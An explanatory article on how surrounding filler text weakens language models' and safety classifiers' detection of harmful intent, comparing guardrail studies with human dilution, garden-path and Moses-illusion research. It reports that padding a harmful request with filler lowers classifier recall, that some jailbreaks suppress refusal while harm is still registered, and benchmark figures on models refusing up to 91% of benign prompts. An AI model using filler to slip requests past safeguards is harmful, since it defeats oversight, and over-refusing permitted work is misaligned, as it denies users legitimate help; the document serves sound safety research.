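# How distractor text degrades a language model's recognition of harmful intent

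## Distractor text, harmful intent and how recognition is measured

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive. People sometimes ask these assistants for help with theft, fraud or violence. Developers train the chat model to refuse such requests, and they run separate models that check conversations for harmful material. Both safeguards work fairly well on a short, plain request but can get worse when harmless text surrounds the same request.

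OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), which presents the company's draft rules for its models, gives the example of a user who asks "What are some tips for getting away with shoplifting?" The ideal response is a refusal. Suppose the same user pastes in twenty pages of an encyclopedia, with the question on page eleven between articles on lighthouses and glaciers. The right response is still a refusal, because the articles have nothing to do with theft and the user wants the same help. The encyclopedia pages are distractor text, which is text that surrounds a request without changing the correct verdict on it. Filler is distractor text that an experimenter adds to lengthen an input.

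### From tokens to a verdict

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The shoplifting question comes to about ten tokens, and twenty encyclopedia pages to more than ten thousand. For each token the model computes a long list of numbers, its internal state at that point, and it builds this state partly from the tokens that came before. Components called attention heads do the gathering. A head gives each available token *j* a score *s*<sub>j</sub> for its relevance to the current token, then converts the scores into weights:

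*w*<sub>j</sub> = exp(*s*<sub>j</sub>) / Σ<sub>k</sub> exp(*s*<sub>k</sub>)

Attention weights are positive and add up to 1, so filler can gain weight only if other tokens lose it. Because a model has many layers with many heads in each, no single weight determines the outcome.

A safety classifier, or guardrail, is a model that labels an input or output safe or unsafe. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested fifteen guardrails on long inputs. Most are language models that developers trained further to output a word such as "safe" or "unsafe". At the end of the input, the model has a score for each of the two words, and the margin is the unsafe score minus the safe score. The model flags the text if the margin is positive. The margin can shrink a lot before the label changes, so measuring it often shows degradation that the label alone doesn't. An activation probe is a small classifier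 that takes a larger model's internal states as input and needs less compute than a guardrail. If a probe scores every token, it needs a pooling rule, such as the mean or the maximum, to combine those scores into one.

In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe how OpenAI traditionally trained models to either answer or refuse, depending on the user's apparent intent. To show the weakness of this approach, they compare two requests for the same technical details about setting off pyrotechnics. OpenAI's model o3 answered the one that looked like an engineering exercise and refused the one with slightly more suspicious wording. For GPT-5, OpenAI moved to three kinds of response: a full answer, a partial answer that stays general and safe, or a polite refusal with an alternative. Training multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score,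 each between 0 and 1, so a plainly unsafe answer scores zero however helpful it is.

Safe partial answers make refusals harder to count. Many studies detect refusals by searching replies for stock phrases such as "Sorry", which would count these answers as failures to refuse.

### Harmful content and harmful intent

Harmful content and harmful intent can each occur without the other. Harmful content is wording that is harmful in itself, such as a slur, a threat or a set of dangerous instructions. Harmful intent is the harmful goal a request serves, whether or not its wording shows it.

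OpenAI (2025) illustrates this with a geometry question in a later version of its rules. The model should refuse a user who plans to build a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre and asks for its volume in order to buy enough explosive. It should answer a user who merely asks for the volume of a spherical bomb of that size, which is about 4.2 cubic metres. Both answers use the same textbook formula, and only the stated purpose differs. The rules also allow the model to classify a hateful post for a moderator, because the content is harmful but the moderator's intent is not.

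Some experiments measure recognition of harmful content, and others measure recognition of harmful intent. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) had models identify harmful content, namely toxic comments, offensive language and hate speech. Tests of refusal concern what a user is trying to do. A model's failure to spot insults among ordinary sentences is evidence, but not proof, that it will also miss harmful intent. Harmful content also doesn't always contain telltale words, and almost 87% of the hateful sentences in the hate-speech data Ghorbanpour and Fraser used are implicit.

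### Context that changes the right verdict

The definition of distractor text is strict because plenty of surrounding text changes the correct verdict. In one of OpenAI's 2024 examples, a user who runs a small shop asks which shoplifting methods to look out for, and the model should answer. The sentence about the shop is not distractor text, and a model is right to become less suspicious because of it. Added words can also make refusal the correct response. Under Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company's Claude models should behave, Claude should answer "How do I whittle a knife?" but refuse if the user adds a clause about killing their sister.

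Nobody can check whether the shop exists, but Anthropic says that unverified reasons still make a malicious purpose more or less likely, and that people who lie to get help are partly responsible for what follows. The company recommends imagining 1,000 users sending the same message, then choosing the response that works best across all of them. Some tasks are so dangerous that a model should refuse them even if only one sender in a million is malicious, while others are fine even if most senders are, because they could do little damage.

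The exercise also gives a test for distractor text. If 1,000 people ask how to get away with shoplifting, putting an article on glaciers before the question does not lower the share who plan to steal. That share is very probably lower if the message describes a shop and asks what its owner should watch for. Psychologists call information like the glacier article nondiagnostic, meaning that it should not change the probability of the conclusion at issue.

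Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *CASE-Bench*, asked people whether a model should answer a problematic query, and found that context had a large and statistically significant effect on their judgements (p < 0.0001). According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench* listing, the benchmark pairs each of 450 queries with one safe and one unsafe context, and about 21 crowd workers judged each item. Models' responses differed from the human judgements most notably in safe contexts, particularly for commercial models. A benchmark that counts every refusal of an alarming query as a success would not detect these mismatches.

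Context can also raise concern. In *Challenges of Evaluating LLM Safety for User Welfare* (2026), evaluators rated advice on money and health from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those who knew the user's circumstances rated the same answers as significantly less safe than those who knew nothing about the user.

An experimenter studying distraction has to choose filler that doesn't change the correct judgment of whether the request is harmful. This is easy with encyclopedia text on unrelated subjects. Text on a related subject is riskier, since a long article on shop security, for example, might reasonably suggest that the user has a professional interest.

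### Unsafe recall and false positive rate

Unsafe recall is the share of harmful inputs that a classifier flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs it flags. Some studies instead report "safe recall", which is 100% minus the false positive rate. The figures below are invented and describe two classifiers, each tested on 100 harmful and 100 harmless passages, first with each passage alone and then with it inside filler.

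| Classifier and input | Harmful passages flagged | Harmless passages flagged | Unsafe recall | False positive rate | Recall minus false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, passage alone | 90 | 10 | 90% | 10% | 80 points |
| A, inside filler | 50 | 10 | 50% | 10% | 40 points |
| B, passage alone | 90 | 50 | 90% | 50% | 40 points |
| B, inside filler | 50 | 10 | 50% | 10% | 40 points |

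Recall falls by 40 points for both classifiers. Classifier A has lost half its ability to tell harmful passages from harmless ones, while classifier B can still tell them apart as well as before but flags fewer passages of both kinds. Lowering B's flagging threshold would undo the change. A report that gave only recall would make the two cases look the same. It also wouldn't show whether a repair had worked, because a classifier can return to 90% recall while flagging most harmless text.

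Real systems differ on this as much as the invented ones. *RefusalBench* tests how models handle prompts about biological research. Nine of the models it tested refuse at least 95% of the clearly dangerous prompts, but their refusal rates on benign prompts range from 3% for Grok 4.20 to 91% for Kimi K2.6. Its main measure is Youden's J, the quantity in the last column of the table.

Ghorbanpour and Fraser found something similar before they added any surrounding text. Given comments one at a time, the small open model LLaMA-3-8B flagged 98% of the toxic ones in a large public dataset, but only 28% of the comments it flagged were toxic. Their figures imply a false positive rate of roughly 30%. Because the model flags so readily, its recall can drop a lot on mixed text, and part of that drop may be a useful correction to its over-flagging.

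### Misreading, underweighting and failure to act

If recall falls and false positives do not change, the model has become worse at recognizing harmful intent. It could have failed at any of several points, and the remedy depends on which one.

Misreading means the model misunderstands what the text says or asks. It might treat the shoplifting question as a quotation from one of the articles. The direct test is to leave the filler in place and ask the model to state what the user wants. A wrong answer is evidence of misreading, but a correct one is weaker evidence against it, because being told to find the request may have helped the model find it.

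In underweighting, the model detects the harmful evidence but gives it too little weight in the verdict. It should still describe the request correctly, but its margin should shift towards "safe" as the filler grows. When Chen and colleagues blocked the classifiers' access to everything except the harmful passage and the fixed text of the input template, recall rose. When they kept the same quantity of random filler instead of the passage, recall fell, so a shorter input was not enough by itself. These results fit underweighting well but do not rule out misreading, since a model that had confused the request with its surroundings would also recover once the surroundings were removed.

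A failure to act occurs when the model recognises harm but does not refuse or flag it. The main evidence that this happens comes from *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. The researchers recorded chat models' internal states at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole input, which comes after the fixed tokens that close the user's turn. States at the first position grouped by whether the instruction was harmful, and states at the second grouped by whether the model went on to refuse.

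To show that the harm and refusal signals have different functions, the researchers shifted the model's states for harmless instructions in the direction that separates harmful from harmless instructions. They added a question about whether the prompt could cause harm and told the model to reply "Certainly" or "No". This shift changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while a shift in the direction of refusal mostly did not. Some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safety training) lowered the refusal signal while the harm signal stayed strong. *HARC* (2026) also treats harmfulness and refusal as separable directions, and describes attacks that suppress them before the model starts to answer.

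In the online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader objected that answering "No" to a question is not the same as declining to help. The researchers accepted that their refusal direction may be a shallow push towards certain words. The objection does not apply to the harm signal, which is what matters for diagnosis. If a probe or a follow-up question returns "harmful" while the model complies, the model has recognised the harm but failed to act on it. The grouping experiments used plain instructions, so they show that a chat model can register harm and still help, but not how often padding causes this.

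Failure to act on recognized harm occurs mostly in chat models, where judging a request and refusing it are separate steps. A simple classifier only outputs a label, so it has no separate step that could fail. A classifier that writes out its reasoning first is an exception, because it could identify the harm and still output "safe".

### What a fair test holds fixed

The harmful passage has to be the same, word for word, with and without filler. If there are several harmful sentences, their number should stay constant. Ghorbanpour and Fraser kept it constant and added only harmless sentences. They avoided setting the harmful proportion directly in that experiment because it depends on the number of harmful sentences and the number of harmless ones, and a change in either could explain the result.

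The request's position also needs care, because models treat the start and end of an input differently. Adding text only after a request leaves the request at the start, while adding text only before it pushes the request to the end. At every length, Chen and colleagues placed each passage at five points, from the beginning to the end.

The effect of total length is harder to isolate, because adding filler both lengthens the input and reduces the harmful share. Dilution is the loss of recognition caused by the smaller share rather than the greater length. To separate the two effects, Chen and colleagues built a second set of inputs filled entirely with copies of the harmful passage. Any drop in recall on those inputs must come from something other than dilution. The control is imperfect, since a passage repeated hundreds of times is an unusual input and gives the classifier hundreds of chances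 to detect it.

The filler must also be harmless, or the label on the padded input is wrong. Chen and colleagues sampled 500,000 Wikipedia articles, cut them into chunks of at most 2,048 characters, and discarded every chunk that any of a group of safety classifiers flagged. But they drew this group from the same fifteen classifiers they were testing, so some of those classifiers had already scored all the remaining text as safe. Such filler might shift a verdict towards "safe" slightly more than ordinary documents would.

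Evaluators need to test harmless passages with the same filler, positions and lengths as harmful ones to measure the false positive rate. They also need to count outputs that are neither "safe" nor "unsafe" separately. Chen and colleagues score an unreadable output as the wrong answer, so a classifier that produces gibberish on long inputs appears in their figures both to miss harm and to raise false alarms.

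## How irrelevant facts and divided attention affect judgements of people

Irrelevant facts can make people's judgements of others less extreme. In 1981, Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley published experiments in which people predicted a student's grade point average. According to Tetlock and Boettger's *Accountability* (1989), people who knew only that the student studied either 3 or 31 hours a week drew strong conclusions about the grades. Others also learned facts that a separate group had rated as completely irrelevant, such as how many plants the student kept, and they predicted grades closer to the average, sometimes much closer.

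Irrelevant information makes people's judgements less extreme, which psychologists call the dilution effect. The term is broader here than it is for classifiers, because the experiments on people added a few irrelevant facts to one or two relevant ones, so the text got longer and the relevant share of it shrank at the same time.

Tetlock and Boettger ran the grade task again with 160 students, who read about a student named Robert. The irrelevant facts included that his friends consider him honest and that he plays tennis or racquetball a few times a month. At least 80% of 45 raters had called each of these facts worthless for predicting grades. Participants knew that the average was about 3.0 and that they should answer 3.0 if they had nothing useful to go on. Among those whose answers were confidential, predictions differed from 3.0 by an average of 0.58 points when based on study hours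 alone and 0.32 points when the irrelevant facts were added.

The same students used an 11-point scale to rate how likely David, a psychotherapy patient, was to be a child abuser, with 6 meaning no more or less likely than anyone else. Some learned that he had violent sexual fantasies and a serious drinking problem, and others that he wanted to adopt a second child and volunteered at a school. Their ratings were 2.35 points away from 6 on average, but only 1.45 points away when the description also included details such as an IQ of 110, a skiing injury and a liking for jokes.

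Each of these averages comes from only 20 students. *Failure to replicate the basic dilution effect in performance prediction* (Highhouse, Freier and colleagues, 2022) repeated the grade task with 796 people in a preregistered study and found no dilution. The effect seems to hold up better in moral judgement. *The Moral Dilution Effect* (2025) reports four studies in which 2,535 participants judged both good and bad people less extremely when the descriptions included irrelevant facts. The effect was more robust for bad people, and it did not arise because the extra details made them seem more human. This is the human evidence closest to judging harmful intent, although the participants were judging people's character rather than what they were asking for.

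### Averaging and the bead example

A task with beads can show which prediction is wrong, which the grade task can't do because nobody knows the correct grade for an imaginary student. *Dilution Effects in Perceptual Information Integration* (Hotaling, Cohen and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that Shanteau published in 1975. Box A held 70% white beads and 30% red, and box B held the reverse. The experimenter drew beads from one of the boxes, returning each bead before drawing the next. After every second bead, participants estimated the probability that the box was A. The beads came out in the order white, white, white, red, white, red (WWWRWR).

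If the two boxes are equally likely at the start, Bayes's rule gives the probability of box A after two white beads as

P(A | WW) = (0.7 × 0.7) / (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 0.49 / 0.58 = 84.5%

Each additional white bead multiplies the odds on box A by 0.7/0.3, and each red bead by 0.3/0.7, so one of each leaves the odds unchanged. The correct answer is therefore still 84.5% after four beads and after six, but the participants' estimates fell.

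| Beads drawn | Correct probability of box A | Mean estimate | Result of averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| WW | 84.5% | 69.3% | 69.2% |
| WWWR | 84.5% | 64.0% | 63.9% |
| WWWRWR | 84.5% | 60.6% | 60.9% |

The last column shows what happens if a person averages the evidence. Each white bead scores 100, each red bead scores 0, and the person starts from a neutral opinion of 50 that counts as much as 3.2 beads. After six beads, four of them white, the average is (3.2 × 50 + 4 × 100) / (3.2 + 6), or 60.9. The weight of 3.2 was chosen to match the first estimate, but the other two follow without adjustment. More white-red pairs would pull the average ever closer to 50, however strong the opening evidence was.

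People can produce this pattern without doing any arithmetic. Lopes (1985), in *Averaging rules and adjustment processes in Bayesian inference*, proposed that they move their old judgement towards what the new evidence would suggest by itself. In one of her experiments, students judged whether a machine was set to make mostly oversized or mostly undersized parts. If a first sample has nine large parts out of ten and a second has six, both point to the oversized setting, so the second should raise confidence. When the weaker sample came second, participants moved their ratings in the right direction only 40% of the time, compared with 92% when the stronger one came second. Lopes had left out 15 of the 39 students because their final ratings reflected only the second sample. Five of the remaining 24 behaved as Bayes's rule requires.

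Averaging can't be the whole explanation. Hotaling and colleagues had 19 students assign faces to one of two families, and varied how strongly the top and bottom halves of each face resembled one family or the other. Participants were less accurate when they saw a strong half with a weak half favouring the same family than when they saw the strong half alone. The loss was larger when the two halves were misaligned. Averaging predicts that adding a weak half will lower accuracy, but it also predicts that participants will do no better with two equally weak halves than with one. They did clearly better with two. Hotaling and colleagues suggest instead that people sample evidence repeatedly, sometimes from one half and sometimes from the whole face, until they have enough to decide.

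### Typicality, conversation and missing evidence

Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley had a different explanation, based on similarity. They proposed that people predict poor grades for a student who resembles their picture of someone with poor grades. Studying 3 hours a week strengthens the resemblance because it fits that picture. Adding that the student keeps plants weakens it, because that detail isn't part of the picture, even though it has no bearing on grades.

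If this is right, the choice of irrelevant facts should matter, and Peters and Rothbart (2000), in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, found that it does. In two experiments, added facts weakened the prediction, left it unchanged or strengthened it, depending on how typical they were of the category. Simple averaging can't explain the strengthening, because a neutral item can only pull a judgement towards the middle. But a fact that fits a stereotype well may not be entirely irrelevant, and if it carries a little real evidence, a stronger prediction may be reasonable.

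Similarity does not easily explain the bead results. Box A is 70% white, so four white beads out of six (67%) resemble it more closely than two out of two (100%). Someone who judged by resemblance to the box should have become more confident as the neutral pairs arrived.

Another possible explanation is that participants apply the usual rules of conversation. People normally mention things for a reason, so a participant who hears about Robert's tennis may assume that the experimenter considers it useful. Igou and Bless (2005), in *The conversational basis for the dilution effect*, tested this with judgements of a product. Irrelevant information diluted the judgements unless the experimenters had warned participants beforehand that some of the information might not be relevant. But Tetlock and Boettger had also told their students that they might or might not find the information useful, and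 dilution still occurred.

Madsen, Hahn and Vorms (2017), in *The dilution effect*, tried to reduce the experimenter's role by presenting the facts as evidence in a murder trial. Their 185 participants estimated the probability that the defendant had assaulted the victim, before and after the evidence. Evidence that he had threatened the victim raised the average estimate by 9.3 points, but by only 4.8 points for people who also read that he took long strides and wore funny, brightly coloured clothes. When named witnesses gave the same evidence, the estimate rose by about 7 points with the threats alone and fell by 1.4 points with the irrelevant testimony added. These results make a purely conversational explanation less likely, but people also expect evidence in a trial to be there for a reason.

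The irrelevant testimony in that experiment came from an unreliable witness, which may have made people doubt the whole case. Madsen and colleagues therefore swapped the witnesses in a second experiment, where 100 people estimated how convinced a jury would be. When a reliable witness described the threats and an unreliable one described the clothes, the irrelevant testimony lowered the estimate from 71.6 to 63.8. When the roles were reversed, the estimate did not change significantly. This result is hard to interpret, because the unreliable witness's account of the threats had already made people less convinced of the defendant's guilt, so there was no incriminating effect to dilute.

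All these explanations assume that the irrelevant facts cause the error. Sanborn, Noguchi and colleagues (2020) challenge that assumption in *A dilution effect without dilution*. They ran five experiments with objectively correct answers and found the usual gap between judgements with and without irrelevant evidence. But participants were fairly accurate when they had both kinds of evidence, and overestimated the strength of the diagnostic evidence when they had only that. *Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect* reports the same pattern for simple visual evidence.

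Sanborn and colleagues think that people fill in missing evidence in a biased way. Someone who knows only that Robert studies 3 hours a week may imagine that he is idle in general, and further facts then replace part of that picture with more ordinary details. This doesn't explain the bead results, where people's first estimate was already too low and the neutral pairs lowered it further. Both errors may exist, in different tasks. LLaMA-3-8B's over-flagging of single comments may be similar to the overestimate in Robert's case.

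### Accountability and sorting as remedies

Tetlock and Boettger found that dilution became much worse when people had a reason to take more care. They told half of their students, before showing them any evidence, that they would later have to discuss their impressions in a recorded interview. In earlier experiments, this kind of accountability had reduced several biases, including overconfidence and the tendency to cling to first impressions. The figures below are average distances from the neutral answer, so a larger number means a more extreme judgement.

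| Facts given | Grades, not accountable | Grades, accountable | Abuse, not accountable | Abuse, accountable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic only | 0.58 | 0.62 | 2.35 | 2.55 |
| Irrelevant facts added | 0.32 | 0.11 | 1.45 | 0.45 |
| Supporting facts added | 0.67 | 0.78 | 2.65 | 3.65 |
| Contradicting facts added | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

Irrelevant facts reduced the distance by roughly 40% for students who were not accountable and by more than 80% for those who were. Accountable students gave slightly more extreme answers when they had only diagnostic facts, and more extreme ones again when further facts supported the same conclusion, so they were not simply being cautious.

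Students also wrote down their thoughts before answering, and these notes suggest how the irrelevant facts affected their judgements. One accountable student took Robert's cheerfulness as a sign that he was superficial and so had poor grades. Another thought he was emotionally unstable because he had never dated anyone for more than two months. Accountable students wrote more complex descriptions of Robert and David, and those who wrote the most complex ones tended to dilute more. Statistically, this complexity explained only part of the effect of accountability.

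Tetlock and Boettger expected the effect to disappear if the extra facts were too remote for anyone to interpret, such as facts about methane storms on Jupiter. Encyclopedia filler about glaciers is about as remote from a question about shoplifting. If a classifier misses the question in such filler, overinterpreting the details is an unlikely cause, but some form of averaging is still possible.

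*Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Kemmelmeier, 2004) reports three experiments with 259 participants in which explicit instructions to tell diagnostic from nondiagnostic information did not reduce dilution. Dilution disappeared only when participants actively removed the irrelevant information before making their judgement. Kemmelmeier takes this as evidence against the conversational account, since people who use a fact only because they assume it is relevant should stop once they have identified it as irrelevant. The result does not fit easily with that of Igou and Bless, who found that doubt about relevance was enough. It does resemble Chen and colleagues' finding that classifiers' recall rose when the researchers blocked access to the filler.

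### Judging someone while doing something else

Like irrelevant facts, a second task can distract someone who is judging a person. In *On Cognitive Busyness*, Gilbert, Pelham and Krull (1988) divide this judgement into three steps. An observer identifies what someone is doing, infers a trait from it, and then corrects the inference for the person's circumstances. The researchers argued that correction takes the most effort and so suffers first when the observer is busy.

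In the first experiment, 47 women watched seven short silent clips of a woman talking to a stranger. She looked anxious in five of them, and subtitles gave the topic of each conversation. Some observers read that those five conversations were about uncomfortable topics, such as sexual fantasies or personal failures, which would explain her anxiety. The others read that they were about relaxing topics, such as world travel, which made it more likely that she was an anxious person. Half of each group also had to memorise the topics.

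Observers with nothing else to do took the topics into account. On a 13-point scale, they rated the woman's general anxiety at 10.31 when the topics were relaxing and 7.79 when they were uncomfortable. Observers who were memorising the topics gave almost the same rating in both cases, 9.28 and 8.88, even though they scored higher on a recall test of the topics, with 11.79 out of 14 against 10.30 for the others. They had the information that should have changed their judgement but did not use it. This looks like underweighting rather than the misreading seen in the Moses illusion, in which people overlook a wrong name in a question.

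Busy observers who remembered more of the topics also tended to make larger errors. They rated the woman as more anxious if the topics were uncomfortable (r = 0.56) and less anxious if the topics were relaxing (r = −0.61). Both correlations fit the idea that the effort observers spent on memorising left them less able to correct their judgements, but they come from groups of just 11 and 13 people.

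In the second experiment, students listened to a man read an essay for or against legal abortion, knowing that the experimenter had assigned him the position at random. The essay was therefore poor evidence of his real opinion. Listeners still rated him as more favourable to legal abortion when he read the essay for it (8.7 on a 13-point scale) than when he read the essay against it (5.4). Among listeners who expected to write and read a speech of their own afterwards, the gap almost doubled, with ratings of 10.6 and 4.2. They remembered his assigned position as well as the others did, and were just as sure of their judgements.

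These samples were small too. The interaction in the first experiment only just reached significance (p = 0.05), and the second experiment had 47 participants left after the researchers removed 16 who had realised they were being deceived. Gilbert and colleagues concede that their data do not prove that people draw on limited mental resources.

Busyness can make judgements harsher or milder. Busy observers thought the woman discussing uncomfortable topics was more anxious than other observers did, and the woman discussing relaxing topics less anxious. A busy human moderator could also misjudge harmful intent in either direction, by missing context that makes an innocent-looking request dangerous or context that excuses an alarming one. Filler shown to a safety classifier is more like the irrelevant facts about tennis and house plants, because it doesn't give the model a second task.

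## How people misread sentences, and whether models do the same

Distractor text can also interfere earlier, while a person is still working out what a passage says. Connelly, Hasher and Zacks (1991) tested this in *Age and Reading* by printing irrelevant words between the words of a story.

Volunteers read aloud stories of about 125 words, printed in italics. In half of the stories, a word or short phrase in upright type interrupted the text every four or five words, and readers had to ignore it. Each of these stories had four different interruptions, which appeared 15 times each. In one story, a student named George travels by car to an archaeological dig near a small lake, and the interruptions are "river", "jeep", "religious" and "digging tools". Readers then answered four multiple-choice questions with six options each. One of the wrong options was always an interruption from the story,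 so a reader could answer that George was riding in a jeep.

The first experiment compared 24 students with 24 adults whose average age was about 69. Students got an average of 3.56 questions right after a clean story and 3.15 after an interrupted one. The older adults' average fell from 3.37 to 2.80. Interrupting words made up 44% of the students' wrong answers on clean stories and 78% on interrupted ones. The clean stories didn't contain these words, but they were still plausible answers. In a surprise memory test after one last story, students recalled an average of fewer than one of its four interrupting words. The interrupting words apparently changed readers' account of the story even though readers barely remembered them, which makes this a case of misreading.

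A second experiment, with 32 people in each age group, separated the effect of the interruptions' meaning from the effect of being interrupted at all. The figures are the average number of correct answers out of four.

| Text between the words of the story | Students | Older adults |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.36 | 3.09 |
| Rows of the letter x | 3.33 | 3.06 |
| Words unrelated to the story | 3.55 | 3.14 |
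| Words related to the story | 3.07 | 2.46 |

Only related words lowered comprehension, but all the distractors slowed reading. Words of either kind slowed both students and older adults more than rows of x's did. Related words slowed the older adults, but not the students, more than unrelated words did. A follow-up, *Aging, distraction, and the benefits of predictable location* (Carlson, Hasher and colleagues, 1995), found that the older readers' disadvantage, which had reached 46 seconds, shrank when the interruptions always came in the same places.

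These results suggest that an encyclopedia article on glaciers would slow a human moderator reading a question about shoplifting but wouldn't cause a misunderstanding, because the two are unrelated. An article on shop security would be more likely to be confused with the question. The comparison with safety classifiers is loose because Connelly's readers could tell from the typeface which words to ignore, and a classifier has no such cue. On the other hand, filler usually doesn't interrupt the harmful passage.

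### Garden-path sentences

Word order can also mislead a reader. In "While Bill hunted the deer ran into the woods," the reader expects to learn what Bill hunted and so takes "the deer" as the object of "hunted." But the next word, "ran," needs a subject, and "the deer" is the only candidate.

The reader now has to make two repairs, taking the deer as the subject of "ran" and no longer as the thing Bill hunted. The sentence then means that Bill was hunting something unspecified while the deer ran into the woods. A comma after "hunted" would have prevented the misreading. Linguists call this a garden-path sentence, because its opening leads the reader to expect a structure that turns out to be wrong.

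Christianson, Hollingworth and colleagues (2001), in *Thematic Roles Assigned along the Garden Path Linger*, suspected that many readers of such a sentence make the first repair and skip the second. Most researchers had assumed that readers either repair the sentence completely or fail to understand it. The team wrote 42 sentences in six versions each and mixed them with 92 ordinary sentences. In Experiment 1a, 36 students saw the words flash one at a time. In Experiment 1b, another 36 read whole sentences at their own pace. Both groups then answered a question such as "Did Bill hunt the deer?" and rated their confidence from 1 to 4.

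The correct answer is "no", but someone may answer "yes" without misreading the grammar, by inferring that a hunter mentioned alongside a deer was after that deer. To measure this tendency, the researchers included control sentences in which Bill hunts a pheasant while the deer runs into the woods. In another version the deer "paced in the zoo", where Bill is unlikely to be hunting it. Long versions added "that was brown and graceful" after "the deer". The table gives the percentage of wrong "yes" answers.

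| Version | 1a, short | 1a, long | 1b, short | 1b, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garden path, deer runs into the woods | 44.0 | 51.2 | 28.6 | 43.7 |
| Garden path, deer paces in the zoo | 20.2 | 43.7 | 11.1 | 31.4 |
| Control, Bill hunts a pheasant | 21.4 | 31.0 | 10.7 | 16.3 |

In Experiment 1b, students who wrongly answered "yes" after the long sentence about the woods had an average confidence of 3.25, against 3.10 for those who correctly answered "no", so they were not guessing. Christianson and colleagues conclude that people often stop once they have an interpretation that is "good enough" to make sense. Such a reader can believe both that the deer ran away and that Bill was hunting it. Researchers now call this good-enough comprehension.

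The description of the deer resembles distractor text, since the deer's colour has no bearing on whether Bill hunted it. Including the description raised the error rate in Experiment 1b by 15 points when the deer ran into the woods and by 20 when it paced in the zoo, compared with fewer than 6 points in the control sentences. The explanation is that readers decide on the deer's role when they reach the noun. Each word between "deer" and "ran" gives them more time to settle into the wrong interpretation, which makes it harder to undo.

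Earlier experiments by Ferreira and Henderson, which Christianson and colleagues describe, suggest that length alone does not make a misread sentence harder to repair. The experiments compared "the brown and furry deer ran" with "the deer that was brown and furry ran". When the description came before the noun, the correction followed right after "deer", and people found the sentences about as easy to repair as ones with no description. They had more trouble when the description came after the noun and delayed the correction. Timing does not explain everything, however. In Experiment 1a, the description added only 7 points to the errors about the deer in the woods, no more than it added in the control sentences.

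The shoplifting question has only one sensible reading from its first word, so filler around it could not produce this kind of error. A closer parallel would be a message that seems innocent at first and reveals a harmful intent many paragraphs later. If models misread text as people do, filler between the innocent opening and the revealing passage should make the harmful intent harder to recognize than the same filler placed before or after both.

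### The Moses illusion

People also overlook a wrong word in a sentence whose grammar is clear. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took aboard the Ark, people usually answer "two", even if they know the Ark was Noah's. Park and Reder proposed in 2004 that this happens through partial matching. Readers compare the whole question roughly with a memory and accept it if enough of it fits, without checking every word against what they know. The question passes because Moses, like Noah, is a male leader from the Bible. People are much more likely to object if the name is Nixon.

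*Moses illusions, fast and slow* (Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys, 2025) tested the common view that the quick answer is wrong and only careful thought reveals the mistake. It collected two answers to every question. In the first experiment, 100 people answered 20 trivia questions, half of which contained a wrong word. They had five seconds to give the first answer while remembering a pattern of four crosses. They then saw the question again, with no time limit and nothing to remember. Participants could always choose the option that the question could not be answered in this form, and the instructions warned that this would sometimes be right.

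Participants answered 89% of the normal questions correctly at the first attempt. On questions with a wrong word, they were right 20% of the time at first and 36% of the time after reflecting for as long as they wanted. Reflection wasn't always necessary, since on average 46% of a person's correct final answers had also been correct the first time. That share fell to 28% in a second experiment, which cut the time limit for first answers to four seconds and used a harder pattern, so reflection does account for many corrections.

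A third experiment, with 200 people, varied how similar the wrong word was to the right one. For example, some participants read about Moses and the Ark, while others read about Goliath and the Ark. Across all the questions, people under time pressure spotted 13.5% of the closely related words and 28.9% of the more distant ones. With unlimited time, they spotted 30.1% and 47.2%. These results support partial matching, although people missed more than half of the distant words in both conditions.

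People were less confident when they missed an error. In the first experiment, confidence averaged 72% for hurried wrong answers, compared with 90% for hurried correct answers to normal questions. Beucler and colleagues infer that people partly register the mismatch even as they answer "two". If so, the Moses illusion involves underweighting as well as misreading, because readers register evidence of the error but give it too little weight to change their answer.

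One result from the third experiment doesn't fit this well. People who missed a distant word were about as confident (73%) as those who missed a close one (74%), although a more obvious error should have caused more doubt. The drop in confidence may partly reflect shaky knowledge of the subject, since the comparison is between wrong answers and correct ones. For a safety classifier, the margin between its "unsafe" and "safe" scores could serve as a measure of confidence. A "safe" label with a reduced margin would suggest that the harmful passage had affected the scores.

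### Models on misleading sentences

Language models make mistakes that look similar. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) asked models which artist designed the Sagrada Familia "located in Madrid". The church is in Barcelona, so a careful reader should object before naming Antoni Gaudí. The paper reports that one version of GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, fell for such questions 72% of the time. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) cites the Moses illusion as a human bias with clear parallels in language models. It also warns against concluding from isolated failures that a model lacks an ability, since people fail in predictable ways too.

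The term "semantic illusion" can make the parallel between people and models look closer than it is. Psychologists use it for overlooked errors like the one about Moses. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses it for any wrong answer from a model that can correctly answer an equivalent question without further training. That definition also covers mistakes on questions with no misleading word.

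Early comparisons found little resemblance between how people and models handle misleading grammar. *Can Language Models Be Tricked by Language Illusions?* (Zhang, Gibson and Davis, 2023) tested four models on three kinds of sentence that people tend to accept despite an error. It measured the probability each model assigned to the sentences and to their critical words. None of the four consistently showed the human pattern, but they did not handle the sentences correctly as written either.

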